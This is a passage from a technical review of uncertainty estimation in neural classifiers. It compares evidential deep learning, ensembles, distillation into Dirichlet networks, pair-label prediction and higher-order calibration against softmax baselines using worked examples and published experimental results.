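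Ranking inputs by spread can also fail to show which ones need more labels. At the minimum of the loss, a kind of photograph with ten training examples has the same spread as a kind with 10,000. Unfamiliar inputs may still stand out, since the loss doesn't fix their spread. The case for ranking inputs with evidential networks is therefore stronger for detecting unfamiliar inputs than for choosing what to label.

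### Whether epistemic uncertainty is the reducible part

The coin test relies on a common definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026), a review, describes epistemic uncertainty as reducible through better data, model refinement or expert judgement. Young's *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that this definition contradicts the standard measure.

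Young's example has two regions of inputs and a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All the training examples come from region A, where each label is a fair coin toss, independent of the bit. In region B, every label equals the bit. The task is to predict the label of an input in region B.

The uncertainty about that label is one bit of entropy. Anyone who knew the hidden bit would be certain of the label, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic when measured by mutual information. But no number of examples from region A reduces it, so by the definition it can't be epistemic. It can't be aleatoric either, because a single label from region B removes it. Young concludes that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both the measure and the definition.

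The proposed solution is to ask which data would reduce the uncertainty. Young divides uncertainty into an aleatoric part, an epistemic part that more data of the same kind would remove, and an epistemic part that only data from a different source would remove. If a system reports one number for both epistemic parts, a reader can't tell whether to collect more of the same data or find a new source.

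The effect can also occur when the training set includes some data from region B. Suppose labels in region B match the hidden bit 90% of the time and one training example in 10,000 comes from there. Young's bound then implies that at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains after about 7,800 training examples. If every example came from region B, ten would bring the uncertainty close to zero.

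More data can increase the mutual information. Suppose a hidden bit and the label are independent coin tosses, and a sensor reports whether they differ. Knowing the hidden bit reveals nothing about the label without the sensor's report, but determines it exactly once the report is known. The report therefore moves one bit of uncertainty from the aleatoric to the epistemic part, while the total stays the same. Young also constructed a regression problem in which the exact mutual information rose from 0.0115 with two training examples to 0.0145 with 32. Because a correct Bayesian calculation can violate the requirement that uncertainty never rises with more data, that requirement is too strict as a general rule.

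Young argues that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data are available. In Young's view, the reply that "reducible" only ever meant reducible in principle, by some data or other, concedes this point. Young adds that researchers rely on the narrower meaning in practice, for example when they validate an uncertainty estimate by showing that it falls as the training set grows. Calibration checks don't reveal the problem, because a model that predicts 50% for region B is perfectly calibrated if the hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

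*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) goes further and treats the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as a modelling choice. It also adds a third category, ontological uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the variables and categories are the right ones. An example is a photograph of a bear given to a classifier whose only classes are fox, dog and wolf. No distribution over the probabilities of those three classes, however wide, can represent this uncertainty.

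Young's argument limits where the test of Bengs and colleagues applies, but it doesn't justify the evidential losses. For inputs unlike the training data, uncertainty should persist however many familiar examples there are. For the coin, every toss gives direct evidence about the unknown probability, so both the standard definition and the standard measure require the uncertainty to vanish as tosses accumulate, yet it remains under the regularised losses.

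## Estimating the spread from several models or several labels

A single network trained on one label per photograph doesn't provide enough information to estimate the spread, so researchers have to either train several networks and measure how much the predictions differ, or collect several labels for each photograph and measure how often they agree. Differences between networks show how much a prediction depends on the training run and the training examples. If labels for the same photograph agree more often than the network's predictions imply, the true class probabilities must vary among photographs that the network can't tell apart.

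### Disagreement between networks

Every training run produces a slightly different classifier. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki trained 100 image classifiers with cross-entropy from different random starting weights and recorded the probability each gave to the correct class of two images. The 100 probabilities were fairly close together for a picture of a deer but varied widely for a picture of an automobile that was harder to classify. They also trained 50 networks on medical images and had each withhold its most uncertain answers until only about 10% of the remaining answers were wrong. The networks could then answer between 56% and 69% of the images, depending on the training run.

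A set of networks trained separately for the same task is called an ensemble. Averaging their predictions usually improves accuracy, and the variation around the average gives an estimate of the spread. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki convert this variation into a Dirichlet distribution by the method of moments, which matches the distribution's mean and variance to those of the data. Let $m_k$ and $v_k$ be the mean and variance, across the networks, of the probability for class $k$. Since a Dirichlet has variance $m_k(1-m_k)/(S+1)$, each class gives its own estimate of the total concentration:

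$$\hat{S}_k = \frac{m_k (1 - m_k)}{v_k} - 1$$

They average these estimates over the classes, leaving out any that are negative or infinite, and set $\alpha_k = m_k \hat{S}$. Suppose five networks classify a fox photograph as follows:

| | Fox | Dog | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Network 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Network 3 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Network 4 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
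| Network 5 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Variance | 0.00625 | 0.00375 | 0.00125 |
| Estimate of $S$ | 24.6 | 23.0 | 71.0 |

The three estimates average 39.5, which gives Dir(31.6, 4.0, 4.0). Its mean equals the ensemble's average prediction, and its spread lies between those of Dir(8, 1, 1) and Dir(80, 10, 10).

The fit is a little too certain in this example. The networks' probabilities for fox have a standard deviation of 0.079, but the fitted distribution gives 0.063, because the networks happened to agree closely about wolf, which raises the average. The fit is also biased towards certainty when the ensemble is small, since the formula divides by an estimated variance. If the networks' outputs are roughly normally distributed, $1/v_k$ is on average twice the correct value with five networks and 4% too high with 50.

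Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki also refined the fit by maximum likelihood, choosing the Dirichlet that makes the ensemble's outputs most probable. On CIFAR-100 this raised accuracy for ensembles of five or ten networks, but the refined predictions were underconfident and had a higher cross-entropy. One possible reason is that the likelihood depends on the average logarithm of each probability, so a few tiny probabilities can pull the Dirichlet's mean away from the ensemble's average prediction.

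The method avoids the unstable training of evidential networks but needs much more computation. The largest ensembles had 50 networks trained for 20 epochs each, or 1,000 epochs in total, compared with 30 for an evidential network. Every new image must also pass through all 50 networks.

Different starting weights don't capture every source of uncertainty either. Suppose networks can't tell apart 97 training photographs, 79 of which show foxes. Each network that reaches the minimum of the loss predicts 0.81 for fox on these photographs, whatever its starting weights. The ensemble therefore has no spread, although the estimated share of foxes among such photographs has a standard error of 0.04.

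### Distilling an ensemble into one Dirichlet network

Distillation trains one network to reproduce the outputs of others, which removes the cost of running all of them on each new image. The usual version copies only the ensemble's average prediction, so it loses the information about disagreement, as *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) points out. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) proposed a method called EnD² that keeps this information by training a Prior Network to output a Dirichlet that fits the predictions of all the members. *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) writes out the loss. For one input and $M$ ensemble members with predictions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$, it is

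$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \Gamma(\alpha_k) - \log \Gamma(S) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\alpha_k - 1)\, \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p_k^{(m)}$$

This loss is minus the average log density of the Dirichlet at the members' predictions. For the five networks in the table, it is −3.51 for the moment fit, −2.69 for Dir(8, 1, 1), which is too wide, and −3.09 for Dir(80, 10, 10), which is too narrow. The values are negative because a density can exceed one. The loss can penalize both errors because its target is a set of probability vectors for the same input instead of a single label.

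*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* acknowledges that a Dirichlet can't represent every kind of disagreement. Suppose there are two classes, and half of a large ensemble puts the probability of dog at 0.9 while the other half puts it at 0.1. The Dirichlet with the same mean and variance is Dir(0.28, 0.28), which concentrates its density near 0 and 1, where no member's prediction lies.

Training can also fail to converge when there are very many classes. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) describes the remedy, Proxy-EnD², which builds a single Dirichlet from the ensemble's predictions and then trains the network to match it by minimising the reverse KL divergence.

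Shen and colleagues use a different kind of ensemble because they want the spread to reflect the training data as well as chance in training. Their method, bootstrap distillation, has three steps:

1. Draw 100 random subsets, each containing 80% of the training examples.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on each subset with cross-entropy.
3. Train one Dirichlet network on the predictions of all 100, using the EnD² loss. The temperature starts at 5, which softens the predictions, and falls to 1 during training.

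In their experiments, the distilled network's mutual information fell steadily towards zero as the training set grew, unlike that of the usual evidential networks. They expect this can be proved but leave the proof to later work.

The spread shrinks as it should, but it may be too small. If a network can't tell apart 100 photographs, 80 of which show foxes, the share of foxes has a standard error of 0.04. But that share varies between random 80% subsets with a standard deviation of only 0.02, because any two subsets have most of their photographs in common. Randomness in training adds some variation in real networks, but it isn't guaranteed to make up the difference.

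Shen and colleagues also tested how well mutual information separates familiar images from altered and unfamiliar ones. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the average AUROC over four test sets was 94.9% for bootstrap distillation, 94.3% for belief matching and 93.3% for EnD². The differences were larger for CIFAR-100, where EnD² averaged 75.7% and belief matching 70.6%, though belief matching's scores on individual test sets varied by 5 to 10 points between runs. They conclude that distillation has a clear advantage, but that advantage depends on the ensemble. A third version of distillation trains only one network and creates variation by randomly switching off some of its units (dropout). It did worse than belief matching on both data sets, averaging 87.8% on CIFAR-10 and 58.8% on CIFAR-100.

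The distilled network classifies an image in one pass, but 100 other networks must be trained first. Shen and colleagues tried ensembles of 5 to 100 networks and found that detection kept improving as the ensembles grew, especially on CIFAR-100.

### A loss that rewards disagreement

The expected losses of evidential deep learning penalise spread. *Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) instead subtracts a variance term, so training favours models whose predictions differ.

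An averaged prediction can have a lower cross-entropy than any of the models that contribute to it. Suppose 1,000 blurred photographs show 505 dogs and 495 wolves, and two models classify them. Model A always gives dog a probability of 0.9, and model B always gives wolf 0.9. Model A's average cross-entropy is 1.193 and model B's is 1.215, but the average of their predictions, 0.5 for each class, has a cross-entropy of 0.693.

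Bayesian updating would not produce this average. If the two models start with equal odds, each dog multiplies the odds for model A by nine and each wolf divides them by nine, so ten more dogs than wolves make the odds about 3.5 billion to one. The posterior then puts nearly all its weight on model A, and the prediction is 0.9 for dog. Masegosa proves that, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the best single model even when an average would predict better. An average can predict better only when no model matches the truth, which is usual in practice.

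The remedy follows from a sharper version of Jensen's inequality. Let $\bar{p}_y$ be the average probability that the models give to the label $y$. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_y[-\log \bar{p}_y]}_{\text{loss of the averaged prediction}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_y\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{models}}[-\log p_y]}_{\text{average loss of the models}} - \;\mathbb{E}_y\!\left[\frac{\text{Var}_{\text{models}}(p_y)}{2 \max p_y^2}\right]$$

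where the maximum is over the models. With equal weight on models A and B, the right-hand side is 1.204 − 0.099 = 1.105, which is lower than the 1.193 for model A alone. Minimising it therefore keeps both models.

Masegosa turns this inequality into a training loss by replacing the unknown averages over new data with averages over the training set. The loss also includes a KL penalty, divided by the number of training examples, for departing from a prior distribution over models. The prior therefore matters less as the data grow, unlike the prior in evidential losses, which is applied to every example.

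Masegosa's loss is consistent with the penalty on spread, because both come from the gap between the average loss and the loss of the averaged prediction. An evidential network minimises the average loss over a distribution it outputs, so it can close the gap by narrowing that distribution. Masegosa instead aims to minimise the loss of the averaged prediction, which requires subtracting the gap from the average loss.

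Whether disagreement between two models looks good or bad depends on what we hold fixed. Suppose both models classify a photograph of a fox. If the average of their probabilities for "fox" stays at 0.8, disagreement raises their average loss. If their average loss stays at 0.223, the loss of a prediction of 0.8, disagreement raises the averaged probability. For example, models that give 0.9 and 0.711 average 0.806, which has a loss of 0.216.

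However, disagreement that lowers the loss doesn't necessarily measure lack of knowledge. In the dog and wolf example, the two models disagree however many photographs there are, because only their average can express an even chance. The usual way of splitting the entropy of 0.693 would classify 0.368 as epistemic, although nearly all of the entropy comes from randomness in the labels. Masegosa shows a similar effect in a straight-line fit to data that are noisier than the model allows. The new method varies the height of the line so that the combined prediction is as noisy as the data.

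### Two labels for the same input

A coin with a completely unknown bias is as likely to land heads on a single toss as a fair coin. Two tosses distinguish them. A fair coin lands heads twice with probability 1/4, while for the unknown coin the probability is the average of $p^2$ over all biases from 0 to 1, which is 1/3. Cross-entropy on pairs of tosses therefore depends on the spread:

| Prediction | Two heads | Two tails | One of each | Loss if biases are uniform | Loss if all coins are fair |
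|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Unknown bias | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.330 | 1.445 |

The losses treat heads-tails and tails-heads as separate outcomes. The correct prediction has the lower loss whichever kind of coin the bag contains. No loss on single tosses can achieve this.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, apply this to classifiers. They collect two independent labels for each image, for example from two people, and train a network with ordinary cross-entropy to predict the pair. With ten classes, the network has 100 outputs. They compare it to a student who copies from someone else's exam. Seeing one label helps the network to predict the other only if it doesn't already know the class probabilities. The benefit gives an estimate of the variance:

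$$V(y) = P(y)\,\big[P(y \mid y) - P(y)\big]$$

where $P(y)$ is the predicted probability of label $y$ and $P(y \mid y)$ is the probability of a second label $y$ given that the first was $y$. Suppose the network gives fox a probability of 0.8. If that rises to 0.818 after it sees one fox label, $V$ is 0.0145 and the standard deviation is 0.12, as for Dir(8, 1, 1). If it rises only to 0.802, the standard deviation is 0.04, as for Dir(80, 10, 10).

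Johnson and colleagues prove that if the network's predictions of pairs are calibrated, $V$ is exactly the variance of the true probability among inputs for which the network gives the same output. They also show that, for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the true probability differs from the prediction by $\sqrt{V/\beta}$ or more for at most a fraction $\beta$ of such inputs. At $\beta = 0.1$ this gives margins of 0.38 and 0.13 for the two fox examples, so the bound is conservative. It holds on average over inputs like those in the training data and may not hold for unfamiliar ones.

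Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images that more than 50 people labelled, so the shares of their votes approximate the true class probabilities. The other methods trained on the same two labels per image as separate examples. In a harder version of the task, Johnson and colleagues added classes and scrambled the centre of each image. For each method, the table compares its predicted variance with its actual squared error, which should be equal when both are summed over classes.

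| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

SNGP is a network design whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of unknown functions. The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its spread did not change because all eight networks failed in similar ways. The evidential network underestimated its error by a factor of eight or more, partly because its mean predictions were poor. Pair prediction's estimates were close to its actual error on both tasks, although some pair networks overfitted and produced negative variances, which Johnson and colleagues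 discouraged with a penalty.

The same idea works for text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about the digits of π, such as that a certain digit is even. Their score for a statement is $P(y)/P(y \mid y)$, which equals 1 if the model knows the probabilities exactly. For a calibrated model, one minus the average score is an upper limit on the share of false statements. In the experiment, the share was usually slightly below this limit. Filtering by the score kept more statements at a lower error rate than filtering by the model's own probabilities. But some scores exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed statements had scores of about 10,000 or more.

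The two labels have to be independent. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a model trained to predict pairs can estimate only the total uncertainty if each input has just one real label. If someone fills in the missing label by copying the first, the network learns that the second label always matches, so $P(y \mid y)$ is 1. For a fox probability of 0.8, the formula then gives a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, the full variance of the label.

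### Joint predictions without repeated labels

Osband, Wen and their colleagues developed epistemic neural networks to make good joint predictions, meaning predictions for several labels at once, although the networks are trained on single labels. Their main design is the epinet, a small network attached to a large ordinary one. The epinet takes the large network's internal features and a random vector $z$, and adds to the logits a correction that depends on $z$. Each draw of $z$ therefore gives a different prediction, as each member of an ensemble would. If one draw gives each of two photographs a 0.9 probability of showing a fox, and another equally likely draw gives each 0.7, the joint probability of two foxes is (0.81 + 0.49)/2 = 0.65, compared with 0.8² = 0.64 if the network treated the labels as independent.

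Since the loss uses single labels, the spread has to come from the epinet's prior function, a random function of the features and $z$ that training never changes. The trainable part of the epinet can learn to cancel this function's variation where there are plenty of examples, but the variation remains where there are few. *Epistemic Neural Networks* proves that for a linear model with normally distributed noise, this kind of training approaches exact Bayesian regression as the dimension of $z$ grows. The theorem uses squared error on randomly perturbed targets, and the paper presents it as a sanity check. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a deep classifier's prior function has the right amount of variation.

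In tests on shifted data, *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) found that epinets made much better joint predictions than a standard image network or an ensemble, while using little more computation than the standard network. In the CIFAR-10H comparison of Johnson and colleagues, an epinet underestimated its error, predicting 0.015 when the actual error was 0.071. On the harder task its estimate was proportionally closer, at 0.087 against an actual error of 0.163.

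### Higher-order calibration

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends pair prediction to any number of labels. In its example, a model gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. The X-rays with this prediction may all be ambiguous, or half may show a bone that clearly needs a cast and half a bone that clearly doesn't. If two doctors independently label each X-ray, all four combinations of answers are equally common in the first case, while in the second the doctors always agree.

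A model is higher-order calibrated if, for each distribution over class probabilities that it outputs, the true class probabilities of the group of inputs with that output follow the same distribution. The correct output is a point mass at 50% for the ambiguous X-rays, and half the weight at 0% and half at 100% for the mixture. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a higher-order calibrated model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty equals the average true randomness of the labels in the group, and that its epistemic estimate equals the average KL divergence between the inputs' true probabilities and the group's mean. Neither result requires assumptions about how the data arise.

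Nobody can observe the true probabilities, so a weaker version of the condition uses inputs with $k$ labels each and requires the model to predict the distribution of those $k$ labels correctly. Pair prediction is the case $k = 2$. The weaker and full versions differ by at most $K/(2\sqrt{k})$ for $K$ classes, on a scale where two predictions that are certain of different classes are 2 apart. With 100 labels per input, this limit is 0.1 for two classes and 0.5 for ten.

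Two labels per example are often enough to estimate the average aleatoric uncertainty. If uncertainty is measured by $p(1-p)$ instead of the logarithmic entropy, this average is the average of $p$ minus the average of $p^2$, and the average of $p^2$ is how often both labels are positive. Both labels are positive for 1/4 of the ambiguous X-rays and 1/2 of the mixture, so the aleatoric uncertainties are $1/2 - 1/4 = 1/4$ and $1/2 - 1/2 = 0$.

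An existing classifier can gain a calibrated spread without retraining. The procedure groups inputs that receive the same prediction, gathers $k$ labels for each input, and computes each input's label frequencies. The collection of these frequencies becomes the predicted distribution for the whole group. Ahdritz and colleagues show how many inputs per group are sufficient. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, the number is about 1,000 with two classes and two labels per input, 8,200 with ten classes and two labels, and 12.8 million with ten classes and ten labels. Collecting multiple labels is practical when several annotators can look at the same image, or when the labels come from a large model that a smaller one is learning to imitate. It is impossible for outcomes that happen only once, such as whether a patient recovers.

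These methods use a narrower meaning of epistemic uncertainty than the coin test did. Suppose a kind of photograph always has a true probability of 0.8 for fox. Pairs of labels are used to measure variation in the true probability, and here there is none, so the correct spread is zero, even if the network has seen only seven examples and its estimate is poor. The guarantees require a calibrated network, though, and a network trained on so few examples is unlikely to be calibrated.

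*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a test for two-class models that works with single labels. The paper calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among inputs that receive exactly the same distribution over class probabilities, the share of positive labels equals that distribution's mean. This is stricter than checking all predictions with the same mean together. For example, a model might give two equal-sized groups of photographs a mean fox probability of 0.8, with a narrow distribution for one group and a wide one for the other. If foxes make up 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, the errors cancel when the groups are checked together, but this test detects them. The test doesn't check whether the spread has the right size, because a model that passes would still pass if it doubled the width of every distribution without moving the means.

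## How the losses compare with cross-entropy in experiments

Evidential losses could still be worth using if they made networks more accurate, better calibrated or better at ranking their answers by reliability, even if the learned spread is a poor measure of what a model doesn't know. A fair test compares them with a softmax network of the same design, trained with cross-entropy and a well-chosen weight decay, with a temperature fitted to held-out examples. Few studies include all of this, as most leave out the temperature and some leave out the softmax network altogether.

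How much the missing temperature matters depends on what a study measures. Temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged but can change calibration a great deal. It usually has little effect on how inputs rank by confidence. The ranking is the same at every temperature when there are two classes, but some inputs can swap places when there are three or more. For example, if a network outputs logits of (4, 0, 0) for one photograph and (4, 1.2, −20) for another, the first has the higher top probability at $T = 1$, 0.96 against 0.94, but the second does at $T = 2$, 0.80 against 0.79.

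### Accuracy

Sensoy and colleagues reported in 2018 that their evidential network classified 99.3% of MNIST digits correctly, against 99.4% for a softmax network. On images from five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the evidential network scored 83% and the softmax network 76%. The softmax score is low for a five-class task. In the 2025 evaluation by Pandey and colleagues, larger evidential networks reached 95% on all ten classes. The seven-point gain in 2018 may come more from overfitting by the small softmax network than from the loss.

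Later experiments found no such advantage. Pandey and colleagues trained evidential networks on four data sets, with three runs each, using cross-entropy on the Dirichlet mean and different functions for turning outputs into evidence. The networks ranged from a small convolutional one for MNIST to a transformer for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Test accuracy was:

| Data set | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential |
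|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.5 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.5 | 75.6 | 75.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 33.1 | 90.3 | 90.0 |

The original method uses ReLU, which works on digits but fails on harder datasets. With ReLU and expected squared error, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only about 36%, nearly 40 points below a softmax network. The softmax network therefore reached roughly 75%, about the same as the softplus and exponential versions.

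In *Evidential Transformation Network*, Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) took networks that already worked well after training with cross-entropy and trained them further on a small extra data set, once with cross-entropy and once with an evidential loss. Two of the four tasks were image classification. The other two were multiple-choice tests for the open-weight language model Llama 3.1 8B: RACE (reading comprehension) and OpenBookQA (elementary science).

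| Task | Before the extra training | After cross-entropy | After evidential loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet | 79.6 | 46.0 | 33.0 |
| RACE | 89.7 | 89.5 | 84.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.8 | 87.1 | 80.3 |

The first column is the accuracy of Chun and colleagues' method, which rescales a network's outputs without reordering the classes and so keeps the original accuracy. The evidential loss reduced accuracy more than cross-entropy did on every task, although the gap on CIFAR-10 is within the variation between runs. One plausible reason is that the evidential loss pulls each output towards a Dirichlet with a total concentration of about 10,000, far from anything the original training encouraged. The ImageNet figures mostly show how easily training on 10,000 extra images can badly degrade a network that learned from more than a million.

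Pandey and colleagues also compared evidential models with softmax on face restoration, where the network chooses one of its stored codes at each of 256 positions in the image. The softmax version reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, the usual measure, where higher is better) of 21.90 decibels. An evidential version with the exponential function reached 21.46, or 21.79 with the added term that restores learning on examples without evidence.

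The evidential network outperformed softmax only when it used its uncertainty. At positions with high vacuity, it blended the ten codes with the most evidence instead of choosing one, and PSNR rose to 22.33. This is a practical benefit, but the softmax network in this comparison always chose a single code, even though it also assigns a probability to every code and could have blended the top ten where its confidence was low.

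### Calibration

The missing temperature does most harm to calibration. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki made the broadest comparison of evidential methods in this group of studies, but did not include a softmax network. They trained six evidential versions of an 18-layer network, ten times each, on four data sets. These were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, 10,015 photographs of skin conditions in seven classes, and 3,662 photographs of retinas in five classes. All the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The versions differed in the loss, the regulariser and the function that produces evidence.

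No version was best on every dataset. On CIFAR-100, the version with expected squared error, a KL regulariser and the exponential function was the most overconfident, and 18.2% of its wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8. The figure for the best version, which used softplus and didn't add one to the evidence, was 5.3%. On the skin photographs, the exponential version was the best calibrated of the six. The version with expected cross-entropy and a penalty on the total concentration was the worst on both the skin photographs and the retinal images.

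Adding one to each class's evidence probably explains part of the CIFAR-100 result. The versions without the added one generally had a lower cross-entropy on test images. With 100 classes and no evidence for the wrong ones, a confidence of 0.99 requires a total concentration of 9,900, compared with 600 for the seven classes of skin photographs.

On the skin photographs, the network trained with expected cross-entropy was right 76% of the time but had a test cross-entropy of 1.71. That is worse than the 0.98 that a network with the same accuracy would score by giving its top class a probability of 0.76 on every image and splitting the rest equally among the other six. Fitting a temperature would probably have removed much of this gap, and Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki set aside images for that kind of correction, but the comparison doesn't include a rescaled version. The exponential network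 scored 0.72, better than the 1.01 that a constant confidence would give at its accuracy.

The Dirichlet fitted to 50 softmax networks had the lowest cross-entropy, 0.56. Because it used 50 networks instead of one, this result doesn't show whether the evidential losses improve on a single softmax network.

Calibration gains of one evidential method over another are hard to interpret without a temperature-scaled softmax baseline. Temperature scaling takes almost no compute and can remove most of a softmax network's calibration error, so an evidential method that improves on another may still do worse than a rescaled softmax network. A fair test would also rescale the evidential network, since its errors can be just as systematic as those of softmax. For example, strong KL regularisation makes it underconfident on nearly all inputs.

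### Withholding wrong answers

The most careful comparison with softmax is a May 2026 study by Hayta and colleagues, who trained nine versions of a compact speech network to identify which of 30 short words a person said. They trained each version five times for 200 epochs, with the same data processing and learning-rate schedule. At test time, the system withheld its most uncertain answers until the rest met a required accuracy of 99%, 99.5% or 99.9%.

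Total accuracy is the share of all recordings that the system both answers and gets right. The softmax network got 97.2% of recordings right when it answered all of them. To reach 99% accuracy on the recordings it answered, it had to withhold answers on only about 2.6% of all recordings, most of which it would have got wrong. To reach 99.9%, it had to withhold answers on about 11.5%, which removed 2.7 points of mistakes but also 8.8 points of correct answers, leaving total accuracy at 88.4%.

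The results at the 99.9% requirement depend heavily on which score ranks the answers. Entropy here means the entropy of the mean prediction. The ± figures are two standard deviations across the five runs.

| Network and loss | Accuracy before withholding | Total accuracy, ranked by entropy | Total accuracy, ranked by vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, cross-entropy | 97.2 | 88.4 ± 2.4 | 62.0 ± 17.1 |
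| Softmax, expected cross-entropy | 97.0 | 87.8 ± 6.6 | 50.8 ± 24.5 |
| Softmax, cross-entropy and KL term | 96.8 | 84.5 ± 3.1 | 80.4 ± 7.6 |
| Evidential, expected cross-entropy, no KL term | 96.7 | 75.6 ± 14.1 | 47.1 ± 15.6 |
| Evidential, expected cross-entropy and KL term | 96.9 | 81.6 ± 5.8 | 81.6 ± 5.8 |
| Evidential, expected squared error and KL term | 96.6 | 80.9 ± 5.1 | 80.9 ± 5.1 |

The plain softmax network ranked by entropy has the best result in the table, although it uses neither a distribution over class probabilities nor a special loss. It beats evidential cross-entropy by 6.8 points, which variation between runs can't easily explain. At the 99% requirement the two are much closer, at 96.5% and 95.8%, so the advantage matters mainly for systems that can tolerate almost no mistakes.

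The results are different for vacuity. Cross-entropy doesn't determine the total concentration, so a softmax network is expected to produce a poor ranking. Training on expected cross-entropy didn't improve the result, which was 50.8 compared with 62.0 for the softmax network, but the results varied too much between runs to distinguish the two. Adding the KL term raised the result from 62.0 to 80.4. This agrees with the analysis of the losses, in which most of the usable spread comes from the regulariser and little from the expected loss.

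The KL term lowered the softmax network's result under entropy from 88.4 to 84.5, so adding the term to get a useful vacuity gives a worse system than leaving it out and using entropy.

The two rankings gave nearly identical results for the evidential networks with a KL term. The KL term removes almost all evidence for the wrong classes, so vacuity, entropy and the top probability rank answers in nearly the same order. In these networks, the Dirichlet adds almost nothing to the ranking beyond the mean prediction.

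The study has several limitations. The networks with a KL term had no weight decay and the others did, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the KL term from the effect of removing weight decay. Hayta and colleagues chose the thresholds using the labels of the test recordings, which a deployed system wouldn't have. A requirement of 99.9% allows one mistake per 1,000 accepted answers, so a few confident errors can move the threshold a long way, which is probably why the runs vary so much. The study uses one data set, tests only on recordings of familiar words, and doesn't include a temperature-scaled network. The last omission is minor here, since temperature scaling would change the order of the entropies only slightly.

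An evidential network trained on cross-entropy of the mean scored 83.6% under both rankings, much like the networks with a KL term, although Hayta and colleagues list it as having none. This is unexpected, because their approximation theorem suggests that it should behave like the version with expected cross-entropy and no KL term, which scored 47.1% under vacuity. Either the small difference between the two losses has a large effect on training, or the runs did include the KL term. Hayta and colleagues compare this network only with the KL-regularised version and conclude that the simpler loss preserves the original's behaviour.

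Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki tested withholding uncertain answers on the skin photographs. They ranked answers by the total variance of the Dirichlet and chose the threshold on a separate set of images so that about 10% of the accepted answers would be wrong. They then tested each network on 1,002 new images. Of the six networks, one evidential network was the best calibrated on this data set and the other was the worst.

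| Method | Accuracy on all images | Share answered | Accuracy on answered images | Answered correctly, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cross-entropy, penalty on total concentration | 76.1 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 57.8 |
| Expected squared error, KL term, exponential | 75.2 | 55.8 | 91.4 | 51.0 |
| Dirichlet fitted to 50 softmax networks | 79.7 | 70.0 | 89.9 | 62.9 |

The ensemble answered the most images, with slightly lower accuracy on them. The badly calibrated evidential network answered more images than the well calibrated one, at almost the same accuracy. A network's probabilities can be poorly calibrated and still rank its predictions usefully.

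The ensemble also handled rare conditions better, with a macro F1 score of 0.59 compared with 0.40 and 0.44 for the evidential networks. Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and weights all classes equally, however rare. A network can reach high accuracy on skin photographs while missing most cases of the rarer diseases. Withholding answers didn't solve this problem, as the evidential networks' scores rose only to 0.43 and 0.52 on the images they answered.

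The table has no row for a single softmax network, but the 50 trained on medical images answered between 56.4% and 69.3% of cases at the same error rate. If those images were the same skin photographs, one evidential network's 63.3% is within the range of those training runs, the other's 55.8% is just below it, and the ensemble's 70.0% is just above it.

Two other evaluations compare evidential methods only with each other. Pandey and colleagues measured each network's accuracy on the CIFAR-100 images it was most confident about. On the most confident half, accuracy was 95.9% for a softplus network, 96.5% for an exponential network, and 96.4% for an exponential network with the added term. These differences are too small to favour any of them, and a softmax network might well have scored about the same.

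Shen and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images by total uncertainty to test how well it separated wrong answers from right ones. They compared eight existing methods with their own bootstrap distillation. The six that learn directly from labels performed about equally well despite their different losses. The best results came from networks that learned to imitate several ordinary cross-entropy classifiers. Comparing these networks with the classifiers themselves would show how much of the advantage came from the Dirichlet output and how much from having several networks.

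### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

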